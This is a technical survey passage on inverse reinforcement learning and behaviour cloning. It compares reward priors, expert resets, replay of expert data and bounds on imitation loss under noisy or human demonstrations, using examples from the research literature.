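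This assumption is easier to defend when researchers trained the expert themselves, because they know its algorithm and often its reward, and so can check the assumption directly. With human experts, they need other evidence. For example, they could ask the person who went back to the door why they did so.

### Priors that favour goals

An observer can also make assumptions about the reward. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts from a prior, the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that reward function. To favour goal-like rewards, the prior can give each cell a high probability of zero reward and a low probability of a large one. If each cell independently has a 10% chance of a large reward, each additional rewarded cell divides a reward function's prior probability by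 nine, so the observer would need evidence from the demonstrations to favour including the superfluous reward in cell −2.

Such a prior can also protect against other errors. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward is certain to lie on a single transition, discounting no longer affects which policies are optimal, so a wrong discount factor may not defeat the guarantee about optimal policies. On the line, a learner limited to one arrival reward couldn't have wrongly inferred a reward for staying outside the goal. If the true reward is sparse with probability 95% and the learner picks a sparse reward whenever one fits, any guarantee that holds for sparse rewards holds with probability at least 95%.

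Demonstrations can correct a wrong prior only if it gives the true reward a nonzero probability. Suppose the expert has a step cost of 1, but the prior favours the arrival reward alone by 10 to 1. Each direct demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the step cost by 1.76. After three direct demonstrations, the observer still favours the wrong reward by 1.8 to 1, but after five, the observer favours the step cost.

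When two rewards predict the same demonstrations, the choice between them depends only on the prior. An observer who sees only successful, undiscounted episodes on the line can't distinguish the progress reward from the arrival reward, and will always choose the arrival reward if their prior favours goals. This would be a mistake for a task like bed bathing in Assistive Gym, which also rewards a partial wash. An agent trained on a single reward for success would have no reason to wipe if it couldn't clean enough of a person's arm to succeed.

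### Rewards where the expert never went

A learned reward must also be useful in states that the demonstrations don't cover. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *BC-IRL* with a point that moves on a plane towards a goal in the centre. They gave each method four five-step demonstrations, which approached the goal along the arms of an X. They then used the learned rewards to train new policies from starting positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered.

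The maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, learned rewards that were high along the X and low everywhere else. An agent that started between the arms got no signal about where to go. Szot and colleagues attributed this to the methods' objective, which raises the reward on the expert's trajectories relative to the learner's.

Their own method, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. In each round, the learner takes a step of reinforcement learning on the current reward. BC-IRL then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, calculates what small change in the reward would have led to a policy update with less mismatch, and adjusts the reward in that direction. Because the learner explores beyond the demonstrations, the reward has to guide it there too. On the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose steadily towards the goal from every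 side.

After 5 million training steps from the new starting positions, BC-IRL's agents ended at an average distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL. The AIRL and maximum-entropy averages are very uncertain, because each comes from three training runs and has a standard error larger than the average.

AIRL's reward was high at the goal because all the demonstrations met there. When Szot and colleagues trained AIRL for 15 million steps, its agents eventually found the goal, ending at a distance of 0.08 from it. Like AIRL's reward, a true arrival reward would have given them no guidance on the way.

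In the second experiment, a simulated Fetch arm had 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The targets in the 100 demonstrations lay within a cube with 20-centimetre sides. Szot and colleagues then drew targets from larger cubes and compared new policies trained on the learned rewards with policies transferred unchanged. The table shows the success rates.

| Side of the test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | AIRL policy, unchanged | GAIL policy, unchanged | Cloned policy, unchanged |
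|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 37% | 35% |

AIRL's reward generalised well to the 40-centimetre cube, although only an eighth of that cube's volume lies within the demonstrated range. In the largest cube, where that share is about 5%, training a new policy on AIRL's reward worked no better than reusing the old policy. These success rates don't show whether AIRL's reward favoured the wrong behaviour far from the demonstrations or, as on the plane, favoured the right behaviour but made it too hard to find.

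## The search problem inside inverse reinforcement learning

Even when a learned reward is high at the goal, an agent may need a long search to find it. In one such case, Szot and colleagues had to train AIRL for 15 million steps before its agents found the goal. Most IRL methods face such searches throughout training because they have to train a policy on intermediate rewards.

These methods run two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on the current reward by reinforcement learning. The outer loop compares that policy with the expert and changes the reward so that the expert scores higher and the learner lower. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a game between a policy $\pi$ and a reward $f$:

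$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

$J(\pi, f)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under $f$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. If the true reward is one of the candidates, and no candidate gives the expert a higher average return than the learner, then the learner does at least as well as the expert on the true reward. GAIL solves the same game with smaller policy updates.

Swamy and colleagues consider this backwards because copying an expert should be easier than reinforcement learning, yet the method repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem to do it.

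### A tree with a million leaves

An agent starts at the root of a binary tree and turns left or right $T$ times. Each sequence of turns ends at its own leaf, so there are $2^T$ leaves, or 1,048,576 when $T = 20$. The expert always turns left.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy et al., 2024) describes a version of this example in which the outer loop sets the reward to 1 at the expert's leaf and one other leaf, and to 0 everywhere else. The learner isn't given the locations of these two leaves. If it never repeats a path, it needs about 350,000 episodes on average to find one of them, and half the time the leaf it finds is not the expert's. The outer loop then moves the second reward to a different leaf, and the search starts again.

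Swamy and colleagues prove a lower bound using a tree in which each reward function gives reward at only one leaf. In some tasks with $|A|$ actions at each of $T$ steps, standard IRL needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to bring the gap between the learner's and expert's returns down to half the maximum possible return. Only one path through the tree earns the true reward, so the learner must find the expert's leaf to get that close.

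The proof assumes that no two paths in the tree meet, that the candidate rewards are zero except at a single leaf, and that the inner loop ignores the demonstrations. The last assumption matters most, because behaviour cloning would solve this tree from a single demonstration. The bound therefore reflects a weakness of the algorithm rather than the difficulty of imitating the task.

The first assumption fails on the line. Left-then-right and right-then-left both lead back to cell 0, so the 64 action sequences pass through only 11 different cells. When the goal is 20 cells away and the episode lasts 30 steps, there are over a billion sequences but only 51 cells. A random policy rarely finds that goal, but an agent that heads for unfamiliar cells would find it quickly. So the number of different states the agent has to search, as well as the reward, affects how badly a sparse reward hurts the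 inner loop.

### Does a discriminator solve the problem?

The bound also assumes a sparse reward in the inner loop, but GAIL's discriminator scores every state-action pair, so the learner could get a dense reward even if the task's own reward is sparse. If the discriminator rewarded each left turn on the expert's path, the learner could find the path one turn at a time, which would take about 40 episodes at two tries per turn.

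This works only if the discriminator gives partial credit. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) argues that the discriminator may not, because it easily picks up on minor differences. In the paper's example of a cart balancing a pole, if the expert's cart always moves at a speed of 2 and the learner's at 1.9, the discriminator can tell them apart by speed alone and give the learner a low reward, no matter how well it balances the pole.

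GAIL's reward formula, $-\log(1 - D)$, makes this worse. Suppose a confident discriminator gives one of the learner's actions a 0.001 probability of being the expert's, and a better action 0.01. The rewards are 0.001 and 0.010, so the learner gains less than 0.01 by choosing the better action. AIRL's formula, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, gives the same two actions −6.9 and −4.6, a difference of 2.3. But no formula based on $D$ can distinguish the learner's actions if the discriminator gives them all the same low score.

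Zhang and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained the network to reconstruct the expert's state-action pairs well and the learner's badly, and set the reward to $1/(1 + \text{squared error})$. If the network reconstructs a speed of 1.9 as 2 and everything else exactly, the squared error is 0.01 and the reward is about 0.99, so the learner gets credit for being close to the expert.

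On locomotion tasks, this method had an overall scaled score of 0.921, compared with 0.83 for a version with a GAIL-style discriminator. That supports the use of auto-encoders, but it's only indirect evidence that the discriminator's reward was flat. The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks in which the learner has to find a goal.

The learned reward also keeps changing during training. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gap between the expert's and the learner's return under the current learned reward for the first 100,000 steps of GAIL-style training. The gap shrank slowly as the learner improved on one reward, then grew again when the outer loop updated the reward to reflect new differences between the learner and the expert. A dense reward can make each search shorter, but the learner may still have to start over when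 the reward changes.

### Starting from the expert's states

The demonstrations already show which part of the tree matters, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner from states the expert visited, a technique called expert resets. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step.

In the tree, the learner would first start one turn away from the expert's leaf and try both directions. Only left earns a reward, so it learns to turn left there. It then starts two turns away, tries both directions again and follows what it has learned for the last turn. Two tries at each of 20 depths make 40 episodes, or 420 steps.

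In general, the cost of each iteration is at most on the order of

$$\frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. The cost is polynomial because the learner improves one decision at a time from a given state, instead of searching all combinations of decisions. Doubling the tree's depth from 20 to 40 multiplies this bound by about 16, while the number of leaves grows from a million to a trillion.

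A learner that starts only from the expert's states may never find the other rewarded leaf, even if that leaf is worth more, but it doesn't need that leaf to match the expert. Ren and colleagues prove that if the learner does about as well as the expert on average under the proposed rewards, it will do about as well under the true reward. Over many rounds, the average gap between expert and learner under the outer loop's rewards is nearly as large as the gap under whichever single candidate reward separates them most. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the gap under it can't be much larger than that average.

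The drawback is that errors can compound. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on the first of 20 steps in 20% of episodes, never errs otherwise, and loses 1 point on every step of an episode that begins with the mistake. It loses 4 points per episode on average. But if training gives equal weight to starts from all 20 steps, the mistake appears in only one start out of 20, so the average error is 1%. In the worst case, an average error of $\bar\epsilon$ leads to a loss of $\bar\epsilon T^2$ in an episode of $T$ steps, so the same 1% could mean losing 16 points in a 40-step episode. Standard IRL always starts from the beginning, so its training would reflect the full 20% error, and its loss grows only in proportion to $T$.

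Swamy and colleagues propose a practical method, FILTER, which starts the learner from an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and in the usual way otherwise. They tested it on three locomotion tasks with 25 demonstrations each and on two large AntMaze tasks. To make the locomotion tasks harder, they sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, but left the expert's data clean.

Over 10 runs per task, FILTER found good policies much faster than an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked better than 1 for locomotion, but starting only from expert states worked best in the mazes. Swamy and colleagues suspected this was because exploration is hard in a maze, which fits the tree example. They reported learning curves rather than final scores, so the exact size of the gains is hard to determine.

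### Replaying the expert's data

Expert resets need a simulator that can start from any state. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where nobody can place the robot in mid-air halfway through the flip. An alternative is to leave the starting state alone and add the expert's transitions to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that many reinforcement learning algorithms train on. The learner then trains on high-reward states before it can reach them.

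Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, tested this and a second change on four locomotion tasks with maximum-entropy IRL. The learner normally estimates a state's value from the action its own policy would take next, which may be a poor one. With the second change, the estimate also uses the expert's next action when the learner trains on the expert's data. The table shows how many iterations, each with 5,000 steps of policy training, the learner needed to reach 70% of the expert's return.

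| Task | No expert data | Replay | Replay and the expert's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Replay alone nearly halved the training time on two tasks but made almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Most of the 18-fold speed-up on Hopper came from the second change. Training on half expert and half learner data worked better than training on either alone. Wu and Choudhury suggest that with expert data only, nothing lowers the estimated value of states the expert avoids.

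Wu and colleagues also report that replay speeds up learning, but the iteration counts they give for reaching 90% of the expert's return are identical to Wu and Choudhury's. The two papers appear to describe the same runs, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

They also argue that replay can leave the learner with much of the search still to do. The learner doesn't find out from the expert's path that the other paths are bad, so it may still try them all. Their solution is pessimism, which assigns a low value to actions missing from the data. In the tree, the data contains no right turns, so the learner turns left without exploring. This would work less well with a noisy expert, because each mistaken right turn would add that action to the data.

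Ren and colleagues argue that pessimism isn't necessary. Their two hybrid IRL methods train on a mixture of expert and learner data, and one also learns a model of the environment. They prove that the learner can compete with the expert without arbitrary resets, although the guarantees are weaker than those for expert resets. They report that, on continuous control tasks, both methods needed far fewer interactions than GAIL-style training and consistently outperformed FILTER and IQ-Learn.

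Results on goal-based tasks are less encouraging. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* compares its method with several others, including two that mix expert data into the learner's training. With 20 demonstrations per task, neither of those two ever succeeded at inserting a peg, stacking a cube or pulling a cube with a tool in the ManiSkill simulator. MoDem, which trains on the demonstrations more often than on other data, learned quickly at first on the Adroit tasks but then fell behind.

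These methods differ in more than their use of replay, so the comparison doesn't show that replay itself was the problem. But the favourable results come mostly from locomotion, where the learner doesn't have to find a single goal. The AntMaze experiments also suggest that expert resets help in a way that replay doesn't, because FILTER and its baseline both replayed expert data, yet FILTER was still faster on at least one of the two mazes.

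### When the learner cannot match the expert

The guarantees for expert resets and hybrid IRL assume that the learner can do what the expert did. That may be false if a robot copies a person, or if the expert could see things that the learner can't. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways expert resets can then fail. The learner may be able to finish a backflip from halfway through but unable to reach that point, or it may be able to bring a peg to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it.

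If a learner in the tree can't make the tenth left turn, practising from the expert's later states is useless, because the learner will never reach them. Practising from earlier states may teach it to head for a turn it can't make, when it would do better to leave the expert's path sooner.

More demonstrations can't remove this limitation. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a bound for an algorithm that picks the policy whose behaviour is closest to the expert's:

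$$V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{3}{1-\gamma} \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \lVert d^{\pi} - d^{\pi_E} \rVert_1 + \text{sampling error}$$

Here $V$ is a policy's expected return, $\hat\pi$ is the chosen policy and $d$ is the distribution of states and actions a policy visits. More data reduces the sampling error but not the first term, which measures how closely the best available policy can match the expert. This algorithm also requires the transition probabilities, so it mainly shows what is possible in principle.

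Expert resets can still avoid quadratic compounding of errors if, roughly, the learner's policies come close to the best possible improvement at the expert's states under any candidate reward. If they don't, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend adding starting states that the best policy available to the learner would visit. That policy isn't known in advance, so they suggest drawing these states from other data, such as a robot's undirected play or suboptimal demonstrations. In their control and locomotion experiments, extra data helped when it covered that policy's states better.

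### Failed and wandering demonstrations

A noisy demonstration can therefore provide useful starting states, depending largely on whether the expert's mistake can still be corrected. On the line, a learner that starts where the expert has stepped left once can practise recovering. After a second step left, the goal is out of reach, so the remaining states in that episode are unusable as starting points. If the expert slips one time in ten, only about 3% of the states in which it chooses an action are unusable.

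An expert can't undo a wrong turn in the tree, so one that turns right by mistake one time in ten reaches its intended leaf in only 12% of demonstrations. Just before the last turn, 13.5% of its recorded states are still on the correct path, so the learner needs about seven times as many starts to practise that turn as it would with an expert that made no mistakes. This is still far less work than searching a million leaves.

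Noise can be more harmful in the outer loop, which raises the reward for whatever the expert did. If most demonstrations end in failure, the learned reward will favour the states in which they failed. Swamy and colleagues suggested using suboptimal data only to choose starting states, while still learning the reward from good demonstrations. They conjectured that similar guarantees would hold, but this approach requires knowing which demonstrations are good.

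### Goals that suit the learner's ability

Cago, the method in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, uses demonstrations as a series of intermediate goals. It doesn't infer a reward from them, so it is an alternative to IRL rather than a faster version of it. The only environment resets it needs are to the beginning of a demonstration.

During training, Cago counts how often the agent comes close to each state in a demonstration. It finds the last state the agent has reached often enough, for example 100 times, and picks a goal from the states around it. If that state is step 40 of a 100-step demonstration, the goal typically comes from steps 30 to 50. The agent tries to reach this goal, and then a cloned policy explores further from there. Cago learns a model of the environment from these episodes. The agent practises in this model, where its reward is minus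 the estimated number of steps to the goal. This reward is dense even though the task's own reward is sparse.

To test Cago with imperfect data, the researchers removed 20% of the observations, added random noise to the expert's actions, or replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The table gives success rates after a million training steps, averaged over five runs. The Adroit pen task has only one noisy condition because the researchers didn't have its expert policy.

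| Task | Original data | Missing observations | Noisy actions | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a bottle with a stick | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Take a nut off a peg | 80% | 77% | 88% | 96% |
| Turn a pen | 82% | 88% | – | – |

Dreamer, the learning system Cago is built on, reached 68%, 2% and 52% on these tasks with the original data. Cago's success rate on the nut task rose with random actions. The Cago paper attributes this increase to pauses and detours that covered more of the task. The result fits the idea that wandering demonstrations can help as long as they eventually succeed.

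In another test, 30% or 50% of the demonstrations failed. Cago still performed well, while GAIL and three other methods got much worse. But Cago also uses a network that predicts the final goal and learns only from successful demonstrations. This requires a success label for each demonstration, so part of Cago's advantage may come from those labels.

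## What noisy demonstrations cost an imitator

Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so the same demonstrations produce the same policy whether the task gives a reward on every step or only at the goal. The task's reward scheme affects only how much reward the clone loses through its mistakes. When an episode's total reward is at most 1, a mistake can lose at most 1, however long the episode is, but when each of $H$ steps can give a reward of 1, a mistake on the first step can lose all $H$.

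Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived a limit on how far a clone can fall short of the best possible policy. They assumed that no trajectory has a return above 1, which is typical of tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the expected loss is at most

$$\frac{(C^*-1)\,H}{2} + \frac{|S|\,H}{N}$$

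Here $H$ is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count after discounting. $|S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $C^*$ measures the mismatch between the data and optimal behaviour. Without the cap on the return, the worst case grows with $H^2$.

The missing factor of $H$ is largely due to a difference in scale, because a dense reward of up to 1 per step can add up to $H$. As a share of the maximum return, the worst case is the same for both kinds of task. The bound therefore doesn't show that goal-based tasks are easier or harder to clone.

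### How a small mismatch can cause a large loss

Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of the best policy's steps in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of recorded steps with that state and action. $C^*$ is the largest value of $d^*/\mu$ over all states and actions. It equals 1 when the data match optimal behaviour, and it rises when a state-action pair is rarer in the data than under the best policy.

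With $C^* = 1.01$ and $H = 100$, the first term of the bound is 0.5. More data shrinks only the second term, so the bound allows the clone to lose half the maximum return however much data it has.

Such a loss is possible. Suppose a robot has to walk 100 steps to a goal, passing through one narrow doorway. For every flawless walk, the data contain one extra record of a robot turning the wrong way at the doorway. Only one record in 101 is wrong, so $C^*$ is 1.01. But half the records at the doorway show the wrong turn, so a clone that copies these frequencies misses the door half the time.

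The extra records can't come from complete episodes by a single expert. An expert that missed the door half the time would also reach the later states only half as often, and $C^*$ would be 2. More generally, suppose that all demonstrations are complete episodes from the same starting states the clone will face, and that rewards are never negative. The expert's return $J_E$ is then related to the best possible return $J^*$ by

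$$J_E = H\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;\ge\; H\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{C^*}\,r(s,a) = \frac{J^*}{C^*}$$

With unlimited data, the clone gets the same return as the expert, so it loses at most a fraction $1 - 1/C^*$ of the best possible return. For $C^* = 1.01$, that is about 1%.

An imitator risks the larger loss when someone adds other material to the demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues report that engineers in robotics and self-driving commonly simulate short failures that begin from recorded states. A policy trained by behavioral cloning would learn to imitate those failures.

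### What a learner gains from seeing the rewards

Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of records, but the records include the rewards. The cautious version that Kumar and colleagues analysed estimates where each action leads and what it earns, subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with few examples, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. Its loss is at most about

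$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

Both terms shrink as the data grow, even when $C^*$ is above 1. With enough examples, this learner can identify which turn at the doorway leads to the reward, even though the wrong turn is just as common.

If the data match optimal behaviour exactly, the rewards don't help in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues proved that no offline method can then guarantee a loss much smaller than $|S|H/N$, which cloning already achieves up to logarithmic factors. The remaining errors occur in states missing from the data, where neither cloning nor a method that uses the rewards can determine the right action.

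Rewards can also help when only a few states require a particular action. A robot in a wide corridor can move in many directions and still reach the goal, but it has to be precise at the doorway. Kumar and colleagues call states like the doorway critical. They proved that an offline method can beat cloning if an episode contains about one critical state on average, many actions are good elsewhere, and the data cover every action well. The offline method quickly learns to avoid the few bad actions in the corridor, while the clone uses its data to copy exactly how the expert wandered.

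### Four experts on the line

The line task shows how the kind of mistake affects each learner. The next table gives success rates with unlimited data. One clone picks each action as often as the expert did in that cell, and another always picks the expert's most common action there. The offline learner also uses a discounted reward for arrival. No learner's choices depend on earlier steps or on how many steps are left.

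| Expert's behaviour | Expert | Clone, same frequencies | Clone, most common action | Offline learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left by mistake one time in ten | 89% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Goes straight to the goal in 90% of episodes, moves between cells 0 and 1 in the rest | 90% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Goes back once from cell 1 to check a door | 100% | 75% | 0% or 100% | 100% |
| Always turns back at cell 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

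An imitator can easily remove random slips without any reward, because the right action is still the most common one. Occasional failed episodes also do little harm here. The first clone outperforms the expert that produced them, because it chooses again each time it enters cell 1 instead of repeating the same failure for a whole episode.

The third expert never fails, but its clone fails a quarter of the time. The clone goes left half the time in cell 1, and it runs out of time if it does so twice. If it instead always takes the expert's most common action, the result depends on how it breaks the tie. Giving the clone memory would solve the problem, and a longer time limit would prevent most of the failures.

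No learner can recover from the fourth expert's mistake, since no demonstration contains the step into the goal.

### Tests in grids, mazes and robot manipulation

Kumar and colleagues first compared the methods on ten-by-ten grids with a reward of 1 at the goal and lava that made success impossible once the agent entered it. The agent moved in an unintended direction 10% of the time. The grids had one critical state, three critical states, or a layout in which every state was critical. Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy. But when that policy's data came from different starting states, offline learning did much better than cloning. In the grid with three critical states, the offline methods' lead also grew as the researchers replaced more of the data with random behaviour.

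They then tested a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. The robot received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The expert data were 5,000 successful episodes from a scripted policy, and the noisy data were 5,000 episodes from a noisier version of the script. The noisier script opened or closed drawers successfully in only 40% to 50% of attempts and grasped successfully in 70%. CQL, the offline method in these tests, assigns low values to actions that the data don't support.

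| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Close another drawer first | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object out of the way first | 15% | 24% | 86% |

The last two columns compare the same method on clean and noisy data, and it performed far better on the noisy data. This is probably because every expert episode succeeded, so the rewards gave CQL few examples of what to avoid. The noisy data also covered what happens when the robot strays from the expert's path.

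The table shows that clean demonstrations aren't enough for a good clone, since even 5,000 successful episodes produced a clone that failed most of the time. It doesn't show how much noise harms cloning, because Kumar and colleagues gave no scores for cloning the noisy manipulation data.

Their theory supports the use of noisy data less strongly than this experiment does. It gives a bound that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$ if the noisy data cover the important states well enough. But at the setting that produces $\sqrt{H}$, the bound no longer shrinks with more data. For a long task it exceeds 1, the maximum return, so it doesn't guarantee anything.

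The results were also less dramatic on other tasks. In a medium-sized AntMaze, cloning succeeded in 53% of attempts and CQL in 56% when the expert always started from the same place. With demonstrations from varied starting positions, the rates were 55% and 67%. In the large maze, neither method got much above 5%. On seven Atari games, replacing half of the expert data with data from early in the expert's training raised CQL's score on four and lowered it on three.

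CQL needed careful tuning, which Kumar and colleagues did using only the recorded data. Without this tuning, CQL succeeded in only about 20% of attempts in the medium maze. They reported cloning's best result from any point in training, which gave it an advantage.

### Does a longer task make cloning harder?

The usual argument that errors compound is based on the share of steps, $\varepsilon$, on which a clone would choose differently from the expert. If an episode has $H$ steps and its return can't exceed $R$, the loss can reach $RH\varepsilon$, because the clone has $H$ chances to make a mistake and any of them can ruin the episode.

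Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, counted episodes instead. A clone that makes the same choices as the expert throughout an episode earns the same return. If it makes a different choice anywhere, it loses at most $R$. The loss is therefore at most $R$ times the share of episodes that contain a different choice. For cloning that maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, they proved that

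$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat\pi$ is the clone, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The expert must be deterministic and must be one of the candidates.

The bound doesn't contain $H$, but the horizon can still affect it through $|\Pi|$. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. This doesn't happen if the same network chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all imitation learners used in practice.

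The result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' bound, even though their second term contains $H$. They define $N$ as the number of recorded steps, and each episode has $H$ steps, so $H$ cancels when we count episodes instead of steps.

The guarantee is very conservative. On the line, an agent chooses between two actions in each of the nine cells outside the goal, so there are $2^9 = 512$ deterministic policies that depend only on the cell. The formula gives about 800 demonstrations to keep the loss below 10% with 95% confidence, but one direct demonstration is enough because it shows the right action in every cell on the way to the goal.

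For an expert that chooses actions at random, the main term of the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\big(V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\right]$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the expected returns under the expert's own policy, before and after it chooses an action. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, whereas halving the bound for a deterministic expert takes only twice as many. Foster and colleagues proved that no imitation method can avoid the slower rate in general, even if it can ask the expert what to do in new states.

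The variance $\sigma^2$ counts only randomness that affects the return. Under the arrival reward, it is about 0.096 for the expert that slips one time in ten. For the optimal expert that tosses a coin whenever it has time for a detour, it is zero, so these detours don't add to the main term of the bound. (The clone would need to know how many steps are left, because this expert's choices depend on it.)

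These bounds measure the clone's loss relative to the expert rather than the best policy, so a perfect copy of the slipping expert has no loss even though it fails in 11% of episodes.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on episodes of 50 to 500 steps, with rewards scaled so that the expert averaged at most 1. The clone's loss didn't depend on length in Walker2d and fell slightly with length in the Atari game BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. They made both experts deterministic, so we can learn little about noise from these tests.

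Foster and colleagues also tested a goal-based task in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles and earns a reward of 1 for reaching its destination. The loss rose slightly with the number of steps, which they attributed to the more complex policy that a longer road required.

The horizon can matter again if no candidate policy matches the expert. In that case, a small error rate per step can lead to a loss up to $H$ times as large over an episode, and more demonstrations don't remove the error. This problem arises when a person acts from memory but the learner considers only the current state.

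### Demonstrations from people

In their large study of adversarial imitation, Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrations from people with those from trained agents. They used five locomotion tasks and three Adroit hand tasks (pen, door and hammer). Trained agents demonstrated all eight tasks, and people also demonstrated door and hammer, which made ten combinations of task and demonstrator.

Each learner received only every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations. The researchers drew most design choices at random and compared the options by the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, which is roughly the score someone could expect from the best of 13 random settings.

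AIRL's reward formula suited demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's suited demonstrations from people. Showing the discriminator both states and actions usually helped with trained agents, but showing it only the states worked better with people. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, slower training and stronger measures against overfitting. Orsini and colleagues concluded that a discriminator can more easily come to rely on a person's quirks than on a trained agent's.

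They argue that the best formula changes because each one makes the learner minimise a different distance from the expert's behaviour. AIRL's formula corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner ever visits a state that the expert never does. GAIL's corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69. If a learner spends 10% of its time in a state that the expert never visits and otherwise matches the expert, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.036.

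A bounded penalty may help because the learner couldn't match the human demonstrations exactly. People chose when to stop, and some took more than 200 steps, but the learner always had exactly 200. It therefore had to make similar movements at a different speed, which may also be why ignoring the actions helped. People also paused to think, so the most common action in some states was to do nothing.

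This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The human demonstrations differed from the trained agents' in speed, length, pauses and probably success rate, since some of the hammer demonstrations had low returns. People also sometimes stopped before fully opening the door, although the reward was highest when it was fully open. Only two tasks had human data, and Orsini and colleagues scored both with the environment's own dense reward. The results show that the choice of demonstrator can change which method performs best, but not which kind of noise is responsible or how a sparse reward would affect the ranking.

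Plain cloning can work well on human demonstrations of the same tasks. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, it succeeded in 71% of attempts with the hammer, 86% with the door and 73% with the pen. CQL, which received a binary reward for success, reached 78%, 79% and 74%. Neither method ever succeeded at moving the ball. Using rewards made little difference here, unlike in the drawer experiments.

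*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of demonstrations from six people with different levels of skill. It compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks, which included lifting an object, hanging up a tool and using two arms to move an object. Models that took earlier steps into account could be extremely effective, as we would expect if people's choices depend on more than the current state.

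*Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) notes that robomimic also contains data from trained policies. But a trained policy and a skilled person differ in style of movement as well as skill, so comparing skilled and less skilled people on the same task is closer to a test of skill alone. The robomimic researchers found that data from less experienced people can be much harder to learn from.

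*MimicGen* (2023) suggests that this difficulty isn't inevitable. Its system turns a few human demonstrations into a large data set. The developers generated one data set from 10 demonstrations by a person whom robomimic rates "okay" and another from 10 by a person rated "worse". The success rates of the resulting policies differed by only 0% to 14%, which surprised the developers. The policies learned from generated data rather than from the original recordings alone, so generation may have reduced the difference.

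### Clean and noisy data for the same task

Newer benchmarks include several data sets for each environment. *OGBench* (2024) provides 85 data sets across eight types of environment for offline learners that must reach a goal specified at test time. Its manipulation tasks come with "play" and "noisy" data. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) explains that scripted policies produce the play data, and their behaviour is correlated from one step to the next. The noisy data contain larger, less structured random deviations, which make the behaviour worse but cover more states and actions.

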